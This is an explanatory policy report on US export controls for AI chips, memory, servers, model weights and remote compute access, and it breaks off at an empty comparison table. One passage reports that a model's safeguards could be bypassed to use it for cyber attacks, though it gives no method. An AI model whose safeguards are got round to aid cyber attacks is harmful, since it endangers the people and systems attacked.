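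Scarce parts can become easier to get, though. Iraq took its later engines and gyroscopes from old air-defence missiles, which armies around the world owned in large numbers, so rule-writers have to count second-hand stocks as well as factories. The ability to make a part can also spread, although RUSI's Gary Somerville judged in *'Silicon Lifeline'* (2022) that Russia could not reproduce many of the critical chips at the same quality and scale. Russia did not need to learn how as long as it could buy them through China.

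Listing common parts still makes sense if the government mainly wants to raise the buyer's costs or have grounds to prosecute brokers. If it wants to stop production, controlling the machines that make the weapons usually works better. A missile factory may use thousands of imported chips a week but only a few dozen high-precision machine tools. These tools are heavy, carry serial numbers, and need spare parts and software from the manufacturer for years.

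## Setting thresholds for AI chips, memory and servers

Advanced AI chips, like rocket engines and unlike the $2 chips in Russian missiles, are a promising part to control. One company, TSMC, makes most of them, each costs thousands of dollars, and an AI developer needs thousands at a time. The United States has controlled them since October 2022 but has found it difficult to define them in numbers. Nvidia, the leading designer, has repeatedly made chips that fall just outside the limits in force at the time, and BIS has then changed the limits.

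### The two limits of October 2022

The first version, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created ECCN 3A090. It covered a chip that met both of these limits:

- **Processing.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800.
- **Transfer.** It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes (GB) a second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

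Multiplying by the number of bits lets one limit cover different kinds of arithmetic. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both score 4,800. The older supercomputer formula did not count operations on such short numbers.

The transfer limit singled out chips suited to working in large groups. Developers train a big model on thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly.

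Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and could transfer 600 GB a second, so it reached both limits. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but transferred only 400 GB a second. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster rate, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing an A100 with software that a buyer might remove. The company said nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. Nvidia later made a version of the H100 for China. The H100 had about three times the A100's processing power, and the Chinese-market version, the H800, transferred 400 GB a second instead of 900.

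A chip was controlled only if it met both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one property, and it chose the one its customers needed least. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for managing communication, and V3 still came close to the best American models of the time on many tests.

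### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer limit and added a test based on the size of the chip. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines two measures:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

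TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the TOPS or teraFLOPS figure on the data sheet by the bit length.

Under the technical notes, if a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. The speed used in the calculation is the highest the maker claims in a manual or brochure. Exporters leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Including it would double the A100's figure.

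The entry then divides data-centre chips into two groups:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Under 1,600 | Any | Neither |

Exporters needed a licence to send either group to China or other countries of concern. Under the 2023 rule, though, they could send 3A090.b chips to China without one if they notified BIS in advance and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

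Dropping the transfer limit was enough to capture the A800 and H800, although Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density limit would capture them. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, which is over the 4,800 threshold whatever the chip's density.

The density limit deals with a different way round the rule, which BIS described as buying a larger number of smaller chips that would be equally powerful together. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a die of 826 square millimetres. Suppose a designer cut the design into equal parts and sold each part as a separate chip:

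| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| Half | 2,496 | 413 | 6.04 | 3A090.a, because of density |
| Third | 1,664 | 275 | 6.04 | 3A090.a, because of density |
| Quarter | 1,248 | 206.5 | 6.04 | Neither |

Dividing the chip leaves its density unchanged, so the half and the third remain controlled. The quarter is not controlled because its TPP is below 1,600. A buyer who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 A100s would need 40,000 quarter-chips, with the extra boards, cables and power to run them. The rule does not prevent this, but buying 40,000 quarters is much less attractive than buying 20,000 halves.

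### What counts as one chip

A designer could also put four of the quarter-chips in one package. BIS explained how to measure such products in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). The exporter adds up the areas of all the logic dies in the package that use modern, non-planar transistors, counting every layer if the dies are stacked. TPP is also a total, so the package has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, and the same area, 826 square millimetres, and is therefore controlled.

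The same guidance makes it harder to lower the density by adding cheap silicon. The area excludes memory stacks and dies made with older, planar transistors, but it includes memory built into a logic die because the two can't be separated.

A designer can still lower the density by using more modern silicon than the job requires. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside both groups if its density is below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimetres of silicon. If the TPP is above 2,400, the density has to be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres. A lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so a designer would need at least two very large dies to make a chip with less than half the performance of an H100. That is expensive and would use up scarce factory capacity.

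The rule is more lenient towards chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as gaming chips. These are outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was above that limit, with a TPP of about 5,300. For China, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which has about 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

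### The H20 and the memory gap

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, used a full-size H100 die of 814 square millimetres with much of its processing capacity switched off. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density 2.9, so it was just outside 3A090.b on both measures. But it could read its memory at 4,000 GB a second, faster than the standard H100's 3,350.

Memory speed matters most for running a trained model, because the chip has to read through the model's weights to produce each word or part of a word. An H20 could read through 70 GB of weights at most 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, so the H100's greater processing power matters more. Still, for some uses the H20 was a better chip than you would expect from its TPP.

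On 31 December 2024, when the H20 was already on sale in China, BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, again uses a density as its threshold, and covers any stack that delivers more than 2 GB a second for each square millimetre it occupies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A stack that delivers 800 GB a second and occupies 110 square millimetres has a density of 7.3, so it is covered. The control helps to restrict Chinese chip production, because Huawei can order logic dies from SMIC but Chinese companies have struggled to make advanced HBM.

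The paragraph does not apply to memory packaged with a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. Officials judge that package by its TPP and performance density instead. In early 2025, a Korean company therefore needed a licence to send a stack of HBM to China, while Nvidia could send the H20, which contains 96 GB of HBM, without a licence.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that one supplier had packaged HBM with a cheap logic chip, using weak solder so that Huawei could remove the memory. The missile regime's test of whether a buyer could separate or remove the listed item would have been useful here.

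In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory or transfer speed. The letter closed the gap within days, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. But the government dropped the restriction in July, after only about three months. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

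### What a foundry cannot see

TPP and performance density describe a finished chip, but a foundry may know little about the finished chip, as the TSMC dies that reached Huawei through Sophgo showed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons: a customer may lie about performance, a contract may bar the foundry from studying the design, and another company may later package the die into something more powerful.

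BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the TPP limits. The presumption of January 2025 therefore places any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process in 3A090.a. Foundries and packaging companies originally had three ways to overcome it:

1. The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, or is an "authorised" designer. Authorised designers are based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information that it passes to BIS.
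2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can estimate it without trusting the customer, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors per square millimetre in its manufacturing process. A 200-square-millimetre die with 125 million transistors per square millimetre has 25 billion transistors. That is under the limit if the die is packaged alone, but two in one package would have 50 billion, so the presumption would stand. The foundry therefore needs to know who will package the die as well as who designed it.

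The main burden falls on small and new designers, which have to apply for approval or accept reporting requirements. To keep their authorised status, they had to apply by 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. A designer that applies remains authorised for 180 days.

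### Servers that follow the chip

Companies usually buy AI chips already built into servers. A server also encrypts data and may contain other listed equipment, so several control-list entries can describe it. Without a rule to prevent it, an exporter might classify the server as an encryption product and overlook the chip. Many encryption products can be exported under a licence exception.

In its 2022 rule, BIS tried to prevent this with a general phrase covering items elsewhere on the list that matched the performance limits. Exporters complained that they could not tell which products the phrase covered. In 2023 BIS replaced it with a ".z" paragraph in each of nine existing entries, seven for hardware and two for software. A server that fits one of those entries and contains a chip that meets the 3A090 limits falls under that entry's .z paragraph. If no other entry describes a computer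 with such a chip, ECCN 4A090 covers it.

A .z server keeps the licence requirements of its original entry and gains those of the chip. One controlled chip is enough to trigger this, however small its share of the server's price. Exporters must also write ".z" at the start of the product description in their customs filing, which lets officials find these servers in trade data. The .z entries are a useful way to apply a see-through rule to one kind of part without applying it to every part on the list.

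However, the server entries do not add up the performance of a machine's chips. Eight RTX 4090 D cards in one machine have a combined TPP of about 37,600, more than that of two H100s. None of these cards is covered by 3A090, and the rule says that chips excluded as gaming products do not bring a computer under the .z entries, so a powerful machine made of unlisted chips can fall outside them. This gap matters less than the combined TPP suggests, because gaming cards have less memory and slower connections, which makes them poor at training large models. The supercomputer rule and the catch-all controls could also still apply.

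### The licensing changes of 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to send 3A090 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. It gives as examples Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over the TPP limit.

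The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, for which the government had demanded a licence nine months earlier. The H200 still needs a licence, but the government now has a policy under which it may grant one. The memory limit also addresses memory speed, which the 2023 test did not cover.

Unlike the earlier thresholds, the policy also limits quantity. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau. The cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales would not reduce Nvidia's allowance. The cap rises with American sales, regardless of how China might use the chips.

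Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. The government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

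The rules had also become unclear for Chinese buyers outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, report that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. The requirement covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company was located. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to receive an H200. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had, at least for now.

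That guidance did not cover a Malaysian company that might pass chips on to China. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia can still receive the chips without this licence if the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian-owned data centre cannot. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and restricted cloud access to chips, which the next section covers.

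The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the 3A090.a presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster. It makes it harder for a front company in one of those countries to order a chip from a foundry in another country and lie about its performance.

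### Have the thresholds held China back?

Large numbers of controlled chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the H20 restriction. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

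Analysts estimated that in 2024 Nvidia sold China about a million H20s, its main legal product for that market. Their combined TPP was about 2.4 billion. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, their combined TPP would have been nearly as high, at about 2.2 billion. BIS said in 2025 that its controls had been effective but had not entirely prevented diversion.

Chinese production has grown too. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The two figures for 2025 may differ because Huawei still had dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis argued that HBM supply would limit Huawei's output more than the supply of logic dies would. If that is right, the memory control may have done more to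 limit Chinese production than any change to the TPP limits since 2023.

Critics say the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure for this reason in May 2025. Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but Chinese companies have more reason to buy from Huawei when they can't rely on Nvidia. Supporters can point to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

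In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI had earlier calculated that the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Supporters of export controls can point out that a gap has persisted even though China has plenty of engineers and electricity, while critics can point out that the gap is small for a policy meant to deny China the most important hardware.

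The gap between American and Chinese models is a poor test of the thresholds. Chinese developers can narrow it without more chips by learning from published American research and training their models on the output of American ones. They also trained some of their best-known models on chips that the rules allowed at the time. DeepSeek V3 was trained on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so it is evidence against the 2022 transfer limit but not much evidence about the density test that followed.

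A chip shortage may limit how widely Chinese companies can offer a model more than it limits how good their best model is. A developer can concentrate its chips on one training run, but it needs many more to serve millions of users, and more still if those users run agents that work for hours on one task.

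## Controlling model weights and remote access

A Chinese company that can't import enough advanced chips has other ways to benefit from them. It could obtain the weights of a model that someone else trained, use such a model over the internet, or rent chips in a data centre outside China. No chip enters China in any of these cases. Since January 2025 the United States has tried to restrict all three, using a different legal theory for each.

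### An entry for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was the fullest attempt to apply the rules on parts to models. It limited chip exports by country and quantity, and created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. BIS reasoned that weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce, because rivals can often find the design and code in publications or work them out. A thief can also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

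The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting them to any destination required a licence, with an exception available to companies based in 18 allied countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and these allies, the bottom tier contained Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, and the middle tier contained all other countries (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

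A developer had to count the operations used in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the data. The control text explains the arithmetic for a simple network. For each piece of training data, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the data passes through the model. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per weight for each piece of data:

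Training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of data

By this formula, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion words or word fragments would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough for the entry to cover the model.

An inspector with a copy of the weights could count them but could not tell how much data the developer had trained the model on. Applying the entry therefore depended on the developer's own records, much as applying "specially designed" depends on a manufacturer's design file.

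### Training data written by another model

BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by having a large model write the training data for a smaller one. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that other model too.

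Suppose a company trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and 30 per cent of them use text written by a closed model. Training the closed model took 7 × 10^25 operations, and writing the text took 10^24. The total is 1.11 × 10^26, so the entry covers the small model, even though its own training used 40 per cent of the threshold. If the closed model's weights had been published, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25.

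When several closed models supplied the data, the developer counted the training of only the largest. It is unclear how the rule would have applied if ten models had each supplied 9 per cent, because one sentence of the note refers to a single model and another to several. The rule was still unusually thorough, because it required a developer to account for a model that had supplied only data and no physical part of the product. Under the American content rules, by contrast, a manufacturer can often ignore the parts inside an assembly it buys.

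### Published weights and weaker models

The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. This followed the EAR's general exclusion of published information. It is also hard to see how a licence requirement could have restricted access to a file already on thousands of computers.

There was also little point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than a freely available open one. The entry therefore excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. Officials were to compare open models by their results on widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not be controlled, even though that is twice the threshold in the entry's heading.

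The number of operations was not to fall as training methods improved, so the effective threshold could rise but not drop. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from two other government bodies, or ask BIS for a ruling. This is a sensible way to keep a control up to date, and few older list entries have anything like it. Oddly, it also meant that a foreign developer, including a Chinese one, could have released American companies' closed models from control by publishing a stronger open model.

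A third provision dealt with closed models built on open ones. Without a limit, a company could have taken a published model, done a huge amount of further training and kept the result exempt. BIS set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. This resembles the 25 per cent de minimis rule, but is based on computing instead of price.

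### Weights trained abroad

A company could also have moved its training to another country. BIS responded with a version of the foreign direct product rule that covered weights if the model was trained on controlled chips, just as the rule for physical goods can cover chips that a Taiwanese foundry makes with an American etcher.

This version also covered models derived from the original, including fine-tuned and quantized copies. Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This changes almost every number in the file, but the model may work nearly as well, so a rule limited to exact copies would have been easy to avoid.

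This example shows how the provisions would have applied to a derived model. A company in Singapore downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. It trains the model further on controlled Nvidia chips, using another 4.5 × 10^25 operations. It keeps the new weights private but wants to send them to a subsidiary in India.

1. **Is the model large enough?** The total is 1.65 × 10^26 operations, so it is above the threshold.
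2. **Has anyone published these weights?** Only the original ones, so the new weights are not exempt.
3. **Did the company add enough?** A quarter of the original training is 3 × 10^25, which is higher than the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25. The company added more than that, so the model loses the exemption for models built on open ones.
4. **Is it weaker than the best open model?** Suppose matching the best open model would take 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The company's model used more, so this exclusion does not apply either.
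5. **Does the United States have jurisdiction?** The company trained the model on controlled chips, so the direct product rule applies.

The company would have needed an American licence to send the weights to India, and it would have needed one for a quantized copy too. But it could have let the subsidiary use the model through an application programming interface (API), the usual way to send questions to a hosted model, because the rule placed no new restrictions on API access.

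The text behind step 3 is ambiguous. It takes 25 per cent of the operations defined in another note, and that definition includes later training as well as the original run. If the company had added 3.5 × 10^25 operations, it would have exceeded a quarter of the original training (3 × 10^25) but not a quarter of the new total (about 3.9 × 10^25). Measuring against the original training makes better sense. Every model in the entry has a total of at least 10^26 operations, so a quarter of the total is never below 2.5 × 10^25, and the fixed limit would never have any effect if the total were used.

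The test also shares the main weakness of the de minimis rule, since additional computing only roughly measures what a developer has added. A company could use 10^23 operations, a tiny fraction of the limit, to fine-tune an open model on a small collection of laboratory protocols, and make it more dangerous than training on a much larger amount of ordinary text would.

### A control that never operated

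Companies were due to comply with the new requirements from 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce them, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned in February that nothing would prevent this or a later administration from enforcing the requirements. The firm also noted that the government had put many of the same conditions into deals with individual countries.

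BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the rescission removed 4E091 from the control list but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips. The entry is therefore useful as a draft, but there is no evidence of how it would have worked, because no company had to defend its count of training operations and no official had to decide which open model was best.

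### The letter to Anthropic

The government's next attempt to control models was much less detailed. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

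The letter followed a report that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyber attacks. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the report came from a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to officials. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months. It also said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

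On 26 June a second letter released Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not release Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day another developer announced it was limiting the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials got a similar result there by asking. The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

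The first letter relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, because the models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. But the second power is tied to particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person, as BIS did here by requiring the same licence for a Canadian bank as for a Chinese intelligence service.

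There was also a question about what the controlled item was. The Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, while the letter seemed to control the model itself as "technology". In export law, technology means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. (The EAR's definition of technology does contain the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.)

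One customer, Legion LegalTech, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal left little for a court to overturn, so the case was poorly suited to settling whether the department had been right. Such a letter can still affect companies that did not receive one. Legion lost a model it used because its supplier had received a letter.

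### Whether remote access is an export

The letter's boldest claim was that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud services for years. It said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS also took the view that a foreign customer could use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also cites an opinion from 2011 and says companies across the industry have relied on all three.

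The government's best argument is the rule that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is an export. Reddie points out that a foreign national's access to a model could also count as an export, as a release of controlled know-how, even when the user and the server are both in the United States.

Querying a hosted model is less like seeing a controlled drawing than it looks, because a foreign engineer can take away what the drawing contains, while a user does not learn the model's weights. The user receives only an answer, though an answer can sometimes be controlled technology in its own right. The American control list already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. If the model gave a foreign user unpublished technology of that kind, the answer could plausibly be an export.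 A control on those answers would have a firmer legal basis than one on all use of the model, but it would be harder to follow, because a developer would have to classify answers as the model produced them and know each user's nationality.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, and it was still pending when the letter went out. Mayer Brown takes the pending bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power it was using. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

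Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control powerful models in future by identifying the technical properties that concern it and publishing them in its temporary list category for new technologies. This would take longer than sending a letter, but other developers would know whether their models were covered.

### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting chips they could not import. INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to Introl. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had access to restricted chips at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway (Seglsten, 2026, *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*). Under the opinions of 2009 and 2014, neither arrangement needed an American licence merely because the customer was Chinese.

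The Diffusion Rule had placed some limits on remote access. Companies in allied countries that received chips under its main exception had to certify that they would not rent companies based outside those countries enough computing to train a 4E091 model. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also advised cloud providers to ask whether a customer training such a model intended to export it. These conditions ended when the government abandoned the rule.

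The rule of 19 November 2026 deals directly with rented chips. It requires a licence to ship a chip if the seller knows that it will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Shipping the chip is an export by any definition, and the rule does not declare that renting it out is one too. Wiley therefore describes the rule as narrowing BIS's earlier position on remote access without completely reversing it. (Because of an executive order, the rule says "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules said "Artificial Intelligence", but a chip or model does not have to be superintelligent to be covered.)

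This technique has a limit, because a data centre can change its customers after the chips arrive. American rules already treat a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can need a licence just as a shipment can. If a Norwegian data centre begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value, so it has a see-through provision like the ITAR's.

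### How the rule measures computing power

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, roughly equal to 760 H200s or 333 B200s. Operators must also add up the computing power of "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole.

| Chips serving a Chinese company | Total TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|
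| 700 H200s at one site | 11.1 million | Below the limit |
| 800 H200s at one site | 12.6 million | Needs a licence |
| 400 H200s at each of two linked sites | 12.6 million | Needs a licence |
| 400 H200s at each of two unconnected sites | 6.3 million each | Below the limit |
| INF Tech's 2,300 chips, if all were B200s | 82.8 million | Needs a licence |

This is a true aggregation rule, and it is broader than the 2006 supercomputer formula, which ignored computers joined by an ordinary local network. Under it, even a link between two buildings can bring their chips into one total. The rule also partly fills the gap left by the AI server entries, which do not add up the chips in a machine, but it counts only chips that are already controlled.

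The limit is low compared with the old threshold for weights. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. A training run achieving 40 per cent of that speed would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers many customers that could not train a model of the size 4E091 covered. A low limit better suits BIS's other stated concern, companies running existing advanced models.

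TPP measures speed, so the threshold applies to how much capacity a customer has at one time, not how much computing it does in a year. A company could also rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without any operator exceeding the limit. Spreading one large training run across ten operators would be slow and difficult, but serving users that way is fairly easy because each request can go to a different site.

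The effect of the limit also depends on whether an operator has to add its Chinese customers' TPP together. Three unrelated companies with 300 H200s each would have a combined TPP of 14.2 million, though each would be far below the limit. The rule's introduction refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so a cautious operator will use the combined figure.

### The exemption for recommender systems

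The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as programs that choose videos for social media users or products for shoppers. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies like ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations.

This part of the rule is also the hardest for an operator to check. The same chip can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, so its specifications don't show how it is being used. The operator has to know what its customer is running, and many cloud customers would not want the operator to look.

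For other uses, officials will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal. A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about whether such earlier arrangements were legal are contestable. The government has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

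BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters will still have to take their questions to BIS.

The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Those chips have never left the country, and under the older opinions, using them remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS the authority to control this kind of remote use.

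Lenders reacted to the rule within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for Asian data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, further review or missing lenders. No cancellations had been reported. A bank financing a data centre for 15 years has to consider who the centre's customers might be throughout that period, so the rule may discourage some projects that would have qualified for a licence.

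## Writing a rule for a system built from several unregulated models

The repealed entry for weights applied to each model separately, and the November rule on rented computing counts only chips that are already controlled. Neither addresses a product whose ability comes from combining models that are each below the threshold. The older rules for parts might do better, and the easiest way to find out is to apply them all to the same two invented products, with invented prices and usage figures.

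System A joins six language models, each trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. A small coordinating model reads each request, divides it into tasks, sends each task to the most suitable of the six models and assembles the reply. The system also has a search tool and a tool that runs code. Six developers made the models, and a seventh company, the integrator, sells the system. The law in this example controls any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so each of the six is at a fifth of the threshold.

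System B has the same design, but the integrator has replaced one of the six models with a controlled one, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The coordinator seldom uses it, and it accounts for $80,000, or 8 per cent, of the system's annual running cost of $1 million.

At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the law would presume that all six models in System A pose systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 because the present one covers too many older models. The presumption would then no longer apply to any of the six.

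| Rule | System A | System B | What it wrongly catches | What the regulator must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
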